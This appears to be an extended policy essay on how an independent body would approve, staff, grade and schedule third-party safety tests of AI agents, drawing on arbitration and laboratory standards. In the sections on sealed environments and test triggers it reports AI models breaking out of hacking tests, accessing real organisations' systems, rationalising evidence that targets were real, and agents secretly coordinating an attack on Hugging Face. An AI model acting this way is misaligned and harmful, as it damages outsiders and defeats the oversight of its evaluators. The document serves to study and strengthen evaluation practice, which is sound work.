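An agent ten times worse than the advertisement would pass about three times in four.

To support the claim of one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a forbidden action. The agent would also have to be much safer than claimed to be likely to pass. One that took a forbidden action once in 10,000 tasks on average would pass only 5% of the time, and even one that did so once in 100,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. The developer could allow for bad luck by permitting one forbidden action, but it would then need about 47,000 tasks.

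Writing 30,000 tasks is tedious, so the developer may be tempted to write 30 and reuse them with different names and dates. That weakens the assumption that the tasks are independent. If the 300 tasks are 30 tasks with ten variants each, and the agent treats all the variants alike, a run with no failures supports only an upper limit of about 9.5% on the failure rate. That limit also applies only to work like the tasks in the test. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

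The same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests in which models tried to break into simulated computer networks, with 30 trials per test and no successes. Taken alone, 30 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who tried 12 times would get in about 70% of the time. The models also failed when OpenAI gave them hints, which is separate evidence that so high a rate is unlikely.

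Instead of writing 30,000 tasks, the office developer could keep its 300 and claim only that the rate is probably below one in 100 for tasks of this kind. That claim would be a much worse advertisement, and some buyers would rightly decide that one in 100 is too high.

### When should the body refuse?

Most defects are fixable, so a first review should usually end with a list of objections. The body should refuse to administer the test if any of these remain:

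- The developer insists on a claim that no result of the test could support.
- The developer won't settle the scoring rules and pass mark before the run.
- The developer keeps the power to stop a run, discard it or hide a departure from the protocol.
- The evaluators can't establish which version of the agent they are testing.
- The developer has trained the agent on the tasks themselves, yet wants to present the result as evidence about unfamiliar work.
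- The test could harm outsiders, for example because the simulated office connects to real systems.

A refusal means only that the body found this test would not show whether the agent is dangerous, not that the agent is dangerous. The body should still publish the refusal and the reason, because otherwise the developer could take the same draft to a more lenient body and nobody would know.

A strict body might also leave buyers with less information. A developer that can't get a test approved may run it anyway and publish the result, as developers do now. So the body should refuse a test only if its defects would make the result misleading. If the test is merely limited, the body should administer it and state the limits in the report.

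### A precedent in consumer arbitration

Many US companies put a clause in their customer contracts that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The company writes the clause, and the customer can only accept or reject it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers such cases, therefore checks the clause before accepting a dispute.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) uses the Consumer Due Process Protocol, a set of fairness principles, as its standard. In 1997 it set up a committee to advise it on such standards. According to an AAA statement, the members came from consumer groups such as AARP and Consumers Union, from the Federal Trade Commission, and from businesses such as the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

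*A Guide to Understanding the American Arbitration Association's Consumer Due Process Protocol* (Shoneck and Currie, 2024) describes how the review works. Specially trained staff read each clause and decide whether it "substantially and materially complies". If part of a clause doesn't, the AAA asks the business to waive that part. If the business won't, the AAA can decline the case, and either side may go to court. Since 2014 the AAA has also kept a public registry of clauses that passed.

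The guide gives examples of clauses that fail. One let the business decide "at its sole discretion" whether the customer had to arbitrate. Another had a club's manager choose the panel from which the customer would pick an arbitrator. A clause that splits the filing fee equally also fails, because the AAA caps the consumer's share (at $225 when Shoneck and Currie wrote). A clause that requires hearings to be in Philadelphia usually fails if the business has customers elsewhere.

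If a business skips the review and a dispute later arises under its clause, the AAA conducts an expedited review and charges the business an extra fee, under a rule quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Is the clarified AAA clause registration rule clear enough* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center lists other reasons the AAA turns cases away, including unpaid fees and misconduct by the business in an earlier case. After turning a case away, the AAA can also refuse that business's future cases.

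The review seems to catch most faulty clauses. In a study summarised by the American Arbitration Association (AAA), 76.6% of sampled clauses fully complied when the case was filed. Among cases that went through review, 98.2% had either a compliant clause or a fault that the AAA identified and dealt with. Because most clauses had no fault, the 98.2% overstates how often the review catches one. If 76.6% of the reviewed clauses also complied, the AAA caught about 92% of the faulty ones. The summary is undated, so the figures may be old.

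Businesses complain that the review is a burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Proposed AAA Consumer and Employment Arbitration Rules* (2025) argue that the AAA should decide only once whether a clause complies, and call changes to the annual registry fee a "trap for the unwary". Other critics think the review does not address the larger unfairness. A clause can meet every principle and still keep a customer out of an ordinary court. In public comments that the American Arbitration Association (2025) collected on its revised rules, one commenter objected to deciding mid-sized disputes on documents alone, since "you can't cross examine a document", and suspected that businesses use these clauses to avoid class actions.

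Approval of an AI test should lapse after a set time or a major update, because the test can become outdated as models and their tools change. The Chamber's argument for a single decision has some merit for contract clauses, which stay the same until someone rewrites them, but much less for AI tests.

Two other differences make an AI developer's test harder to review than an arbitration clause. A trained reader can see that a clause requires hearings in Philadelphia, but judging whether 300 tasks cover the ways an agent might destroy evidence takes expertise and perhaps a trial run. The AAA also has leverage, because a company that names it in a contract may be unable to arbitrate if the AAA declines the case. An AI developer whose protocol fails review loses only the reviewing body's name on the result, unless a customer, insurer or regulator requires it.

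### METR's review of the gpt-oss method

The closest published AI example is probably a review that METR carried out in 2025. OpenAI was about to release the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, after which anyone could retrain it and OpenAI could not take it back. So OpenAI's staff trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained versions of it further in biology and in hacking. They wanted to see whether either version would reach "High", the level of dangerous ability that matters in OpenAI's safety framework.

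OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. The reviewers saw a draft paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the paper's authors. METR (2025) calls the scope intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions about elicitation or additional tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

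METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it carried out eight and part of a ninth, including at least part of every urgent one. It accepted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six for additional tests. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations.

Some of the changes clearly mattered. An earlier version of ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can fix errors in laboratory procedures, had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also wrote a new troubleshooting test from procedures that are not available online, and reported refusals separately from failures due to lack of knowledge.

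OpenAI declined to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best one, because it expected little gain. It also rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, because it thought the test, though imperfect, measured something the others missed. It concluded that neither version of the model reached "High".

The weak point was the pass mark. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests but not in the fourth, ProtocolQA, so requiring a high score on ProtocolQA could determine whether a model counted as dangerous. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI first described a "holistic process" and later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it did not reveal them or explain how it had registered them.

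OpenAI's model card lists the request for clearer criteria among the recommendations it implemented, but METR rates it as only partly met. METR's rating is more accurate, since a reader still cannot tell what score would have stopped the release. An administering body should treat an undisclosed pass mark as a reason to refuse to run the test, at least until the developer files the mark with the body.

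### When Anthropic and OpenAI swapped tests

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Because each company was testing a competitor's product, it didn't have the usual temptation to be lenient. The exercise also showed how a protocol works on a model its writers didn't have in mind.

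*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of a joint exercise with OpenAI. An AI auditor held thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, and another model scored them. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with obvious misuse. Every model except o3 had some problem with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

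But Anthropic had built its testing software for its own Claude models. The software passed tool commands as plain text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated system, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues think this complicates the most tool-heavy scenarios but doesn't substantially change the findings on misuse or sycophancy. They left out another model, o3-pro, because their software didn't support it.

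OpenAI (2025) had similar trouble when it tested Claude models. To test whether models obey a developer's instructions over a user's, it replayed word for word attacks that people had devised against other models. A model could do well simply because nobody had looked for its own weaknesses. In one test of resistance to manipulation, Claude models performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

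The developer and the body should hold a trial run of the office test, because careless scoring will count a task as clean if the agent tries to delete a log but garbles the command. They should try the software on a few practice tasks, look at every error and freeze the set-up before the real run.

Swapping tests between developers is unlikely to replace an administering body. Bowman and colleagues expect such swaps to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They think releasing test materials openly may scale better. OpenAI wanted more standard testing software and saw particular value in independent evaluators such as the US and UK government institutes.

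### Transluce's assessment of OpenAI's tests

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is now examining OpenAI's tests from inside the company. The two announced an agreement in November 2026 for a six-week pilot starting in early December. The pilot is one of four embedded assessments at OpenAI, and it covers the tests the company uses after training to look for conduct such as deception and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). OpenAI describes the question as one of "quality and coverage", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

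A reviewer could usefully ask what the tests cover. OpenAI says its tests for the GPT-6.2 models check whether agents bypass restrictions, mislead users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. It also says it is still working to cover longer interactions and more varied software. A reviewer with access to past transcripts could look for misconduct that none of the tests would have caught.

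Transluce will see selected tests, a large number of transcripts and the written reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It may also try some tests of its own. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce plans to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that Transluce can consult only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. This restriction matters especially for a study of coverage, because OpenAI could leave its weakest tests out of the selection. Publishing refused requests helps only if Transluce knows what to request.

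There are no findings yet. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would bring Transluce closer to the question of what result would make OpenAI hold a model back, which METR couldn't get answered.

### When a reviewer becomes a co-author

A reviewer that finds a weakness in a test will naturally suggest a fix. If the developer adopts the fix and the reviewer then runs the test, the reviewer is partly checking its own work. The reviewer may also find it awkward to refuse to run the test after spending weeks helping to improve it.

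An administering body could avoid this risk by staying silent, but that could leave flaws in the test uncorrected. Reviewers' suggestions improved the gpt-oss method, and it would make no sense for a body to notice a broken scoring rule and say nothing to protect its independence. METR also took less of this risk than an administering body would, because it criticised the method while OpenAI ran the tests.

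A workable rule is that the body identifies defects and leaves the developer to write the replacement. It can tell the office developer that 300 tasks are too few to support a claim of one in 10,000, and let the developer choose between a longer test and a weaker claim. It can also point out that few tasks involve a log. If the body's staff then write 50 new log tasks, they have become test authors, and other people should review those tasks and preferably run them.

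The AAA almost keeps to this line. In its guide, it offers acceptable wording, such as a hearing "within 60 miles of your residence", and tells businesses they can satisfy many of the principles by adopting the AAA's own rules. But it publishes that advice for everyone, before any dispute. An AI body could likewise publish its general requirements and worked examples, rather than design a test privately with each client.

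Readers also need to see who changed what. The body could publish the developer's first draft, its own objections and the final protocol, withholding only details that would be dangerous or would spoil the test. METR's account of its gpt-oss review originally mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one. METR removed the mention at the request of OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential. METR says the edit didn't change its conclusions, but the edit removed evidence of how the review had shaped the method. Readers would need that evidence to judge whether METR had stayed a reviewer.

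## How would the body screen and train evaluators?

Once the body has approved the office protocol, it needs people to carry it out. An operator sets up the simulated office, starts each task and watches for faults. Graders read the transcripts, which record what the agent did, and mark each task as a pass or a fail. A senior reviewer decides the unclear cases. A careless operator could let the agent reach real computers, and a grader who hopes to work for the developer could excuse the agent for deleting a log. The body therefore has to check these people for both competence and conflicts of interest.

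### Skills

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss how to staff independent verification organisations (IVOs), the name recent US laws and bills use for outside assessors of AI systems. They cite a survey whose participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification, but also want teams to include people who know the setting in which customers use the system. For the office test, that might be a former network administrator, who would know that many computers automatically delete their oldest logs to save space and so would not blame the agent for those missing logs.

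Even an experienced auditor of ordinary software would need to unlearn some habits. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, warns against running a test once and declaring an AI system verified. An auditor used to more predictable programs might see a failure, rerun the task, get a pass and dismiss the failure as a glitch. In an administered test, that would be the kind of selective rerun the body exists to prevent.

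### What carries over from arbitration

Arbitration institutions also have to supply qualified people whom both sides can accept. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) vets applicants for experience, references and training, then admits them to rosters for different types of dispute. In September 2026 it added 103 people to its commercial, construction, consumer, employment and labour rosters (*AAA® Welcomes 103 New Panelists*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues want similar divisions for AI evaluators, so that someone approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to test hacking ability.

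Arbitrators on the AAA's roster must still be cleared for each case. The AAA's commercial rules require them to disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, including a financial interest in the result and any past or present relationship with the parties or their representatives. This duty lasts until the case ends. Either party can object to an arbitrator, and the AAA makes the final decision. The AAA can also remove an arbitrator on its own initiative, for example for not working diligently.

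Rosters, disclosure and removal would work for AI evaluators with little change, but letting a party challenge an evaluator would not. In arbitration the two sides want opposite results, so each has a reason to object to someone who favours the other. In an administered test the developer is the only party, so it would object to strict evaluators but not to friendly ones.

The body could accept a developer's objections to an evaluator only on stated grounds, such as the evaluator owning shares in a rival. It could also publish a summary of each evaluator's disclosures so that customers and regulators can object too. Parties to an American Arbitration Association (AAA) case can often strike names from a list of candidates without giving a reason, but an AI developer should not have that right.

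### Who is too close to the developer?

Disclosure helps only if the body has decided in advance what it will do about each kind of tie. For the office test, its rules might look like this:

| What the evaluator discloses | What the body does |
|---|---|
| Shares in the developer, held personally or by close family | Excludes the evaluator from the test |
| Shares in a rival developer | Excludes the evaluator too, since a failure could pay as well as a pass |
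| A job at the developer that ended eight months ago | Lets the evaluator explain the agent's tools in writing, but not score |
| Talks about a future job at the developer | Removes the evaluator at once and has someone else rescore recent work |
| Friends or former colleagues on the agent's team | Publishes the tie and pairs the evaluator with someone who has none |
| Public criticism of the developer | Publishes the fact and hides the developer's identity from the evaluator where possible |

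The rule on shares comes from earlier work, endorsed by Kalkar and colleagues, that proposes recusing anyone who holds direct equity in the evaluated company or whose immediate family does. By itself, that rule would let a rival's shareholder grade the test. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a cooling-off period before people move from a developer to an auditor or back again.

Similar rules should apply to the organisation. Kalkar and colleagues say an IVO should not sell advice or repairs to the companies it evaluates, by analogy with a US law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. If the body sold repairs, it could profit from finding faults in the office agent.

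Opinions are harder to screen for. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have views about AI, as long as those views don't settle the findings in advance. They admit that nobody has a good way to measure political or ideological conflicts. Excluding everyone who has criticised a developer would leave only people who are uninformed or supportive.

### The pool is small

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave very few people to do the work. Suppose 40 people are competent to run a test of a model's hacking ability, and four rules each independently exclude a quarter of them. About 13 remain (40 × 0.75⁴). If each test needs an operator, two graders and a senior reviewer, they can staff three tests at a time. The exclusions would probably overlap, since a former employee is more likely than a stranger to hold the developer's shares, so somewhat more than 13 might remain.

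The qualified people also tend to know one another. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire. They cite researchers who found "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and warned of a "monoculture" with similar ideas about which dangers matter. Rules about shares or job offers would not catch this. A grader with no financial tie to the developer may still find its engineers' explanation of a deleted log persuasive because the grader would have given the same one.

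The body could apply the strictest rules to the people whose judgement decides the score. A recent employee of the developer may be the only available person who understands the agent's tools, and can explain them in a written note that others can check. The graders of an office test can come from other fields, such as accounting or forensic laboratories, because teaching them what counts as deleting a log is easier than removing an insider's loyalty to the developer. A biological weapons test needs graders who know the relevant biology, because others can't tell a useful answer from one that only sounds plausible. In such cases, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming a consortium to bring in the missing expertise.

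### Security and confidentiality

Attackers already target evaluators, who may have access to unreleased models, a company's trade secrets and the test itself. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It still treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

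Kalkar and colleagues propose that whoever designates the organisation as an IVO, or a trusted contractor, should check the physical and computer security of the organisation and its staff. Evaluators who mishandle secrets could lose their certification and face legal penalties. The body can also limit what each person could leak by giving them only the access their job requires. For example, a grader needs the transcripts but not the login to the model, and an operator doesn't need the marking scheme. Kalkar and colleagues also want to limit confidentiality agreements so that the company can't use them to withhold necessary evidence or suppress important findings.

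### An environment that should have been sealed

Screening can establish that an operator is honest and qualified, but not that they have set up the test correctly. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The tests involved fictional targets, but the models had internet access even though their prompts said they did not.

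According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first three incidents happened in a test environment belonging to Irregular, one of its outside evaluation partners. Anthropic supplied the prompt. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection, which it blames on a "misunderstanding" between them. It also says that its partners create some of its hacking tests and help run them, so it is unclear whose staff started and watched these runs. An Irregular spokesperson said the company's own investigation was continuing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

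The mistake went unnoticed for months. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found the three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The search also missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a test the same partner had built. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

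In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to bad conduct by the models. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended. These are Anthropic's own conclusions about a failure it was partly responsible for, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

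The division of labour is the worrying part for an administering body. One company wrote the prompt, another built the environment, and apparently neither made sure that the two matched. Independent administration would add a third organisation, so the protocol should name one person who checks the connection before every run and has the authority to cancel the run.

### Training operators

Some general teaching material exists, including the first best-practice guidance from the international network of government AI institutes (now known as NAAIMES), completed in July 2026. NAAIMES (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of AI, and UK AISI says the guidance is meant to support them. But an operator also needs to learn the particular protocol by reading it with its authors and practising on tasks whose results won't count.

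A body could base its test environment initially on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which lists what Anthropic now asks of partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The default is an isolated environment with no internet access, and the operator verifies the isolation before every evaluation. The model also looks for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. The operator confirms that every task has a solution, because an agent that can't finish a task often looks for another way to do it. During the run, a monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

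Anthropic also asks partners to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false. A body administering someone else's test needs to be careful with these instructions, because telling the agent to leave logs alone could be enough to make it pass. The prompt can tell the agent to stay inside the simulated office, but it shouldn't warn the agent about the conduct under test. Any instructions about limits should be in the approved protocol, because an operator who adds them on the day changes the test.

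Trainees could practise on environments with planted faults. An instructor might connect a simulated office's email to a real mail server (inside a second sealed environment) and see whether the trainee notices before starting the agent. Trainees also need practice in taking alarms seriously. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use too long. The body could require a written reason and a second person's agreement before anyone overrides a warning.

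### What testing laboratories have to do

Laboratories that test drinking water or building materials already follow rules that address many of these problems. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to look continually for risks to its impartiality and to protect confidential information. The laboratory must define the competence each job needs, keep records of training and supervision, authorise people for specific tasks, and monitor whether they remain competent. It must also keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work.

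Before using a standard method, the laboratory has to show that it can perform the method properly. It must also validate any non-standard method, which means confirming that the method is fit for its intended use. A developer's office test would be non-standard, so its protocol would need review even if the evaluators were skilled, as Kalkar and colleagues also point out.

The standard allows a laboratory to depart from a method only if it documents, justifies and authorises the departure and the customer accepts it. Requiring the customer's acceptance makes sense when the customer wants an accurate measurement of its own water. In an administered test, the customer would be the developer, which might accept only the departures that help it. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should instead decide on departures, as with reruns, and the body should report every departure.

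Suppose the simulated mail server crashes during task 140 and the operator restarts it. The operator should write down the time, what the protocol required, what happened instead, what the agent had already done, and who decided to continue. Even a two-minute restart needs this record, though trainees may think it excessive. If the agent deletes a log just after the restart, the developer will blame the crash, and the record may be the only way to tell whether the developer is right.

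### Why 90% agreement can be poor

Graders need their own training because many transcripts have no obvious score. For example, two graders might each label 100 borderline transcripts from trial runs in which the agent moved, compressed or overwrote a log without plainly deleting it.

| | Grader B: pass | Grader B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: pass | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Grader A: fail | 5 | 5 | 10 |
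| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The graders agree on 90 transcripts out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them passes 90% of the transcripts, so they would often agree even if they handed out their marks at random. Both would say "pass" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "fail" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), giving 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much better the graders did than chance, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

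κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figure is low because when grader A marks a transcript as a fail, grader B agrees only half the time. Under a protocol that fails the agent for a single deletion, those transcripts decide the result.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If half the transcripts had been failures and the graders had still disagreed on ten, five in each direction, kappa would have been 0.80 with the same 90% agreement. With only 100 transcripts, kappa is also imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.44 runs from about 0.15 to 0.75. The body should therefore publish the whole table and not rely on a minimum kappa.

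### Repairing the scores

The body should first read the ten transcripts on which the two graders disagreed. Each grader was stricter on five of them, so neither is stricter overall. If most of the ten involve compressed logs, the scoring rule is probably unclear, and the developer has to clarify it in writing before the official run. More training will help if one grader overlooked a clear rule, but not if they interpreted an ambiguous rule in different but reasonable ways.

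Both graders should then score practice cases with known answers, since two people who share a misunderstanding can agree and both be wrong. The people who wrote the protocol and the body's reviewers would decide the answers beforehand and record their reasons. The set needs many violations, because a grader who misses one in five still has an 11% chance of catching all ten in a small set (0.8¹⁰), but only about a 0.1% chance of catching all 30 in a larger one. The body should count missed violations and false alarms separately, because a grader who marks every case as compliant can still be right on most of a set that contains few violations.

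In the official run, two graders should score each transcript without seeing each other's marks or knowing what result the developer hopes for. If either marks a fail, the senior reviewer reads the transcript. The body should keep the original marks, because graders who discuss a case usually end up agreeing, and their final marks wouldn't show how uncertain they had been. Two graders with the same training tend to miss the same violations, so double scoring catches fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent. In that case, graders who each missed 20% of violations would both miss only 4%.

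Graders also have to decide when to read the agent's explanation. Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the transcript of its most serious incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model insisted that everything was simulated, and about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning. In another incident, however, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it. Human graders could sensibly score the actions first, then read the reasoning and record whether it changed the score. An AI grader should have to pass the same practice cases as a human one.

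### Requalification, and who sets the exam

Graders who did badly should qualify again on new cases before scoring the official run, because they may remember the answers to the old ones. They should also requalify whenever the scoring rules change. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a professional certificate for evaluators and point to a privacy qualification that holders renew every two years. Renewal every two years may suit general knowledge of the field, but an office protocol could go through several versions in that time.

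People also take more care when they know someone is checking. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose hiding test cases in evaluators' routine work where feasible, an idea they take from proficiency testing in forensic laboratories. For the office test, the body could mix ten transcripts with known answers into the 300 and remove them before calculating the result. If a grader got several of these wrong, the body would have someone else rescore that grader's share.

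Kalkar and colleagues also argue that an IVO can't credibly certify its own evaluators. They want an accredited outside organisation to run the proficiency tests under ISO/IEC 17043, a separate standard for such schemes. Their objection is fair when a body trains its own staff, since it would lose money if too many failed. But they also say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. In the meantime, two administering bodies could set each other's exams and publish how many people failed. They would also need some examiners from outside the field, or the answer key could miss the same things the graders miss.

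## When would tests take place, and how much time and access would evaluators need?

A developer that can't edit the approved protocol or pick the graders can still influence the result through timing. It might offer a test date three days before launch, when a failure would come too late to change anything. It might offer a window so short that the evaluators finish only 100 of the 300 tasks. The unsafe agent in the earlier example, which has a 30% chance of getting through 300 tasks cleanly, would have about a 67% chance of getting through 100 (0.996^100). Or the developer might hand over an early version and keep training it while the evaluators work, so that the published result describes a different version from the one being sold.

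A developer in a hurry could do any of these without meaning to mislead anyone. The administering body therefore has to agree in advance on what triggers a test and how long each step takes.

### What should set off a test?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of timing outside assessments. The loosest is ad hoc, where the developer and the evaluator agree on each assessment individually. This is easy to start, but developers may be more willing to agree when they expect a good result. The four triggers below give developers less choice.

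| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Faults in the version about to go on sale | Later changes, and models that the developer uses only internally | Possible delay to the launch |
| After a material change | New weights, prompts or tools that make the last result out of date | Changes that the developer doesn't report | Evaluators on standby for work they can't predict |
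| At fixed intervals | Gradual drift, and old faults that nobody fixed | Anything that happens and ends between tests | A full test even when nothing has changed |
| Without notice | Conditions that the developer would tidy up for a known date | Versions that evaluators can reach only with the developer's help | Disruption, and staff and equipment always at the ready |

Testing before release is the minimum, because the developer can still act on the results. But some models are never released. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on a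 research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. A body that tested only before releases would not have scheduled a test of that model.

If a material change requires a new test, someone has to define which changes are material. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a large gain in ability, new tools or permissions, a serious incident, or the failure of a safety control. Many of these are visible only inside the company, so evaluators depend on the developer to report them. For the office agent, the body could use a mechanical rule that requires a full test whenever the agent gets new weights or a new tool that can alter or delete files. The body should compare each version with the last one tested rather than the one just before it, because otherwise a developer could make a large change through ten small updates without triggering a test.

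Testing at fixed intervals doesn't depend on the developer's reports, but it is slow to catch problems. Suppose an update makes the office agent unsafe at a random time between quarterly tests, and the unsafe agent has a 70% chance of failing each test. The next test is on average a month and a half away. Because the agent may pass some tests by luck, the average wait for a failed test is 1.5 + 3 × (0.3/0.7), or about 2.8 months. Testing twice as often would halve the wait and double the cost. A known date also gives the developer time to prepare, for instance by selecting the documents that evaluators will see.

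Inspectors of nuclear materials, drug factories and British food businesses already make unannounced visits. To test the office agent unannounced, the body could simply buy an ordinary customer account and run the tasks on whatever version the developer is selling at the time. The body wouldn't see the agent's raw reasoning and couldn't confirm which weights it was testing. Surprise visits to the developer's offices are harder, because evaluators need vetting, company laptops and supervision, and the developer might have to pause a large training run.

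One test can cover several triggers. A developer with one release, three material changes, four quarterly dates and one surprise test would need nine tests a year if each trigger required its own. If quarterly tests are instead due three months after the most recent full test, and the release and changes are spread evenly over the year, the developer would need five.

### A calendar for the 300-task test

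This calendar starts once the body has approved the protocol and trained an operator, two graders and a senior reviewer. It counts working days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer freezes the weights, prompt and tools, and the body records a fingerprint of the weights |
| 2–4 | The operator sets up the simulated office, confirms that it has no internet connection and runs practice tasks |
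| 5 | Last day to postpone |
| 6–8 | Official run, 100 tasks a day |
| 9–10 | Spare tasks replace any void ones |
| 7–15 | Both graders score the transcripts |
| 16–17 | The senior reviewer decides the unclear cases |
| 18–20 | The senior reviewer drafts the report |
| 21–22 | The developer checks the draft for factual errors |
| 23–25 | The body makes corrections, checks that the version on sale matches the fingerprint, and publishes |

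Grading takes the longest. Each grader reads 310 transcripts, including the ten with known answers. At ten minutes per transcript and six hours of reading a day, that takes nearly nine days.

The developer should learn nothing about the scores before day 21. If it could watch the run, it could find a reason to postpone as soon as the agent deleted a log, and the next attempt would amount to a selective rerun. The rules might be:

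- Up to day 5, the developer may postpone once, by at most ten working days. The body publishes the new date and the reason.
- After day 5, the developer can't postpone. If it withdraws access, the report records an abandoned run and the number of tasks completed.
- If the body causes a delay, for example because its operator is ill, it says so.
- If the developer changes the weights, prompt or tools, the calendar goes back to day 1.
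- If more than ten tasks are void, the evaluators repeat the whole run on the same frozen version within ten working days.
- If the agent fails and the developer repairs it, the new version takes a new test with fresh tasks. The first failure stays on the record.

New tasks for each test keep the developer from simply training the agent on the ones it failed, but they are expensive. Five tests a year without repeats would use 1,500 tasks.

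Developers will probably object most to the freeze, since five weeks is a long time to go without changing a product. Some will release the product on day 18 without waiting for the report. The body can't forbid that, but it can announce that the test was unfinished on the day of release.

### How many tests could one team complete?

Each of the four people works on a test for about ten of its 25 days, so the team can begin another before the first one ends. A year has about 260 weekdays. Holidays and illness might take 40 of them, and training and reviewing new protocols another 40, which leaves 180. If reruns and postponements raise the average from ten days per person to 12, the team can complete 15 tests a year. That would cover three developers, with one protocol each, on the five-test schedule. A team that finished each test before starting the next would complete only seven.

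Demand won't arrive evenly, though. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists nine reports from 2025, six of them done in partnership with a developer. Six of the nine came out in the 11 weeks from 31 January to 16 April. A team starting a test every 12 working days would have completed four or five in that time. An administering body would face similar rushes, but METR's yearly total is a poor guide to how many tests a specialised body could handle, because METR also writes its own tests and does other research.

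In 2024, METR said that it couldn't commit to thorough evaluations of all the leading companies at short notice, and that nobody should blame a company if METR lacked the capacity to evaluate it. But it considered companies' willingness to share access and information a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise, especially for less laborious work such as commenting on a company's protocol or placing an observer inside the company. Administering a 300-task test is laborious, so a shortage of staff would probably limit an administering body more than it limited METR.

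### How long have evaluators had in practice?

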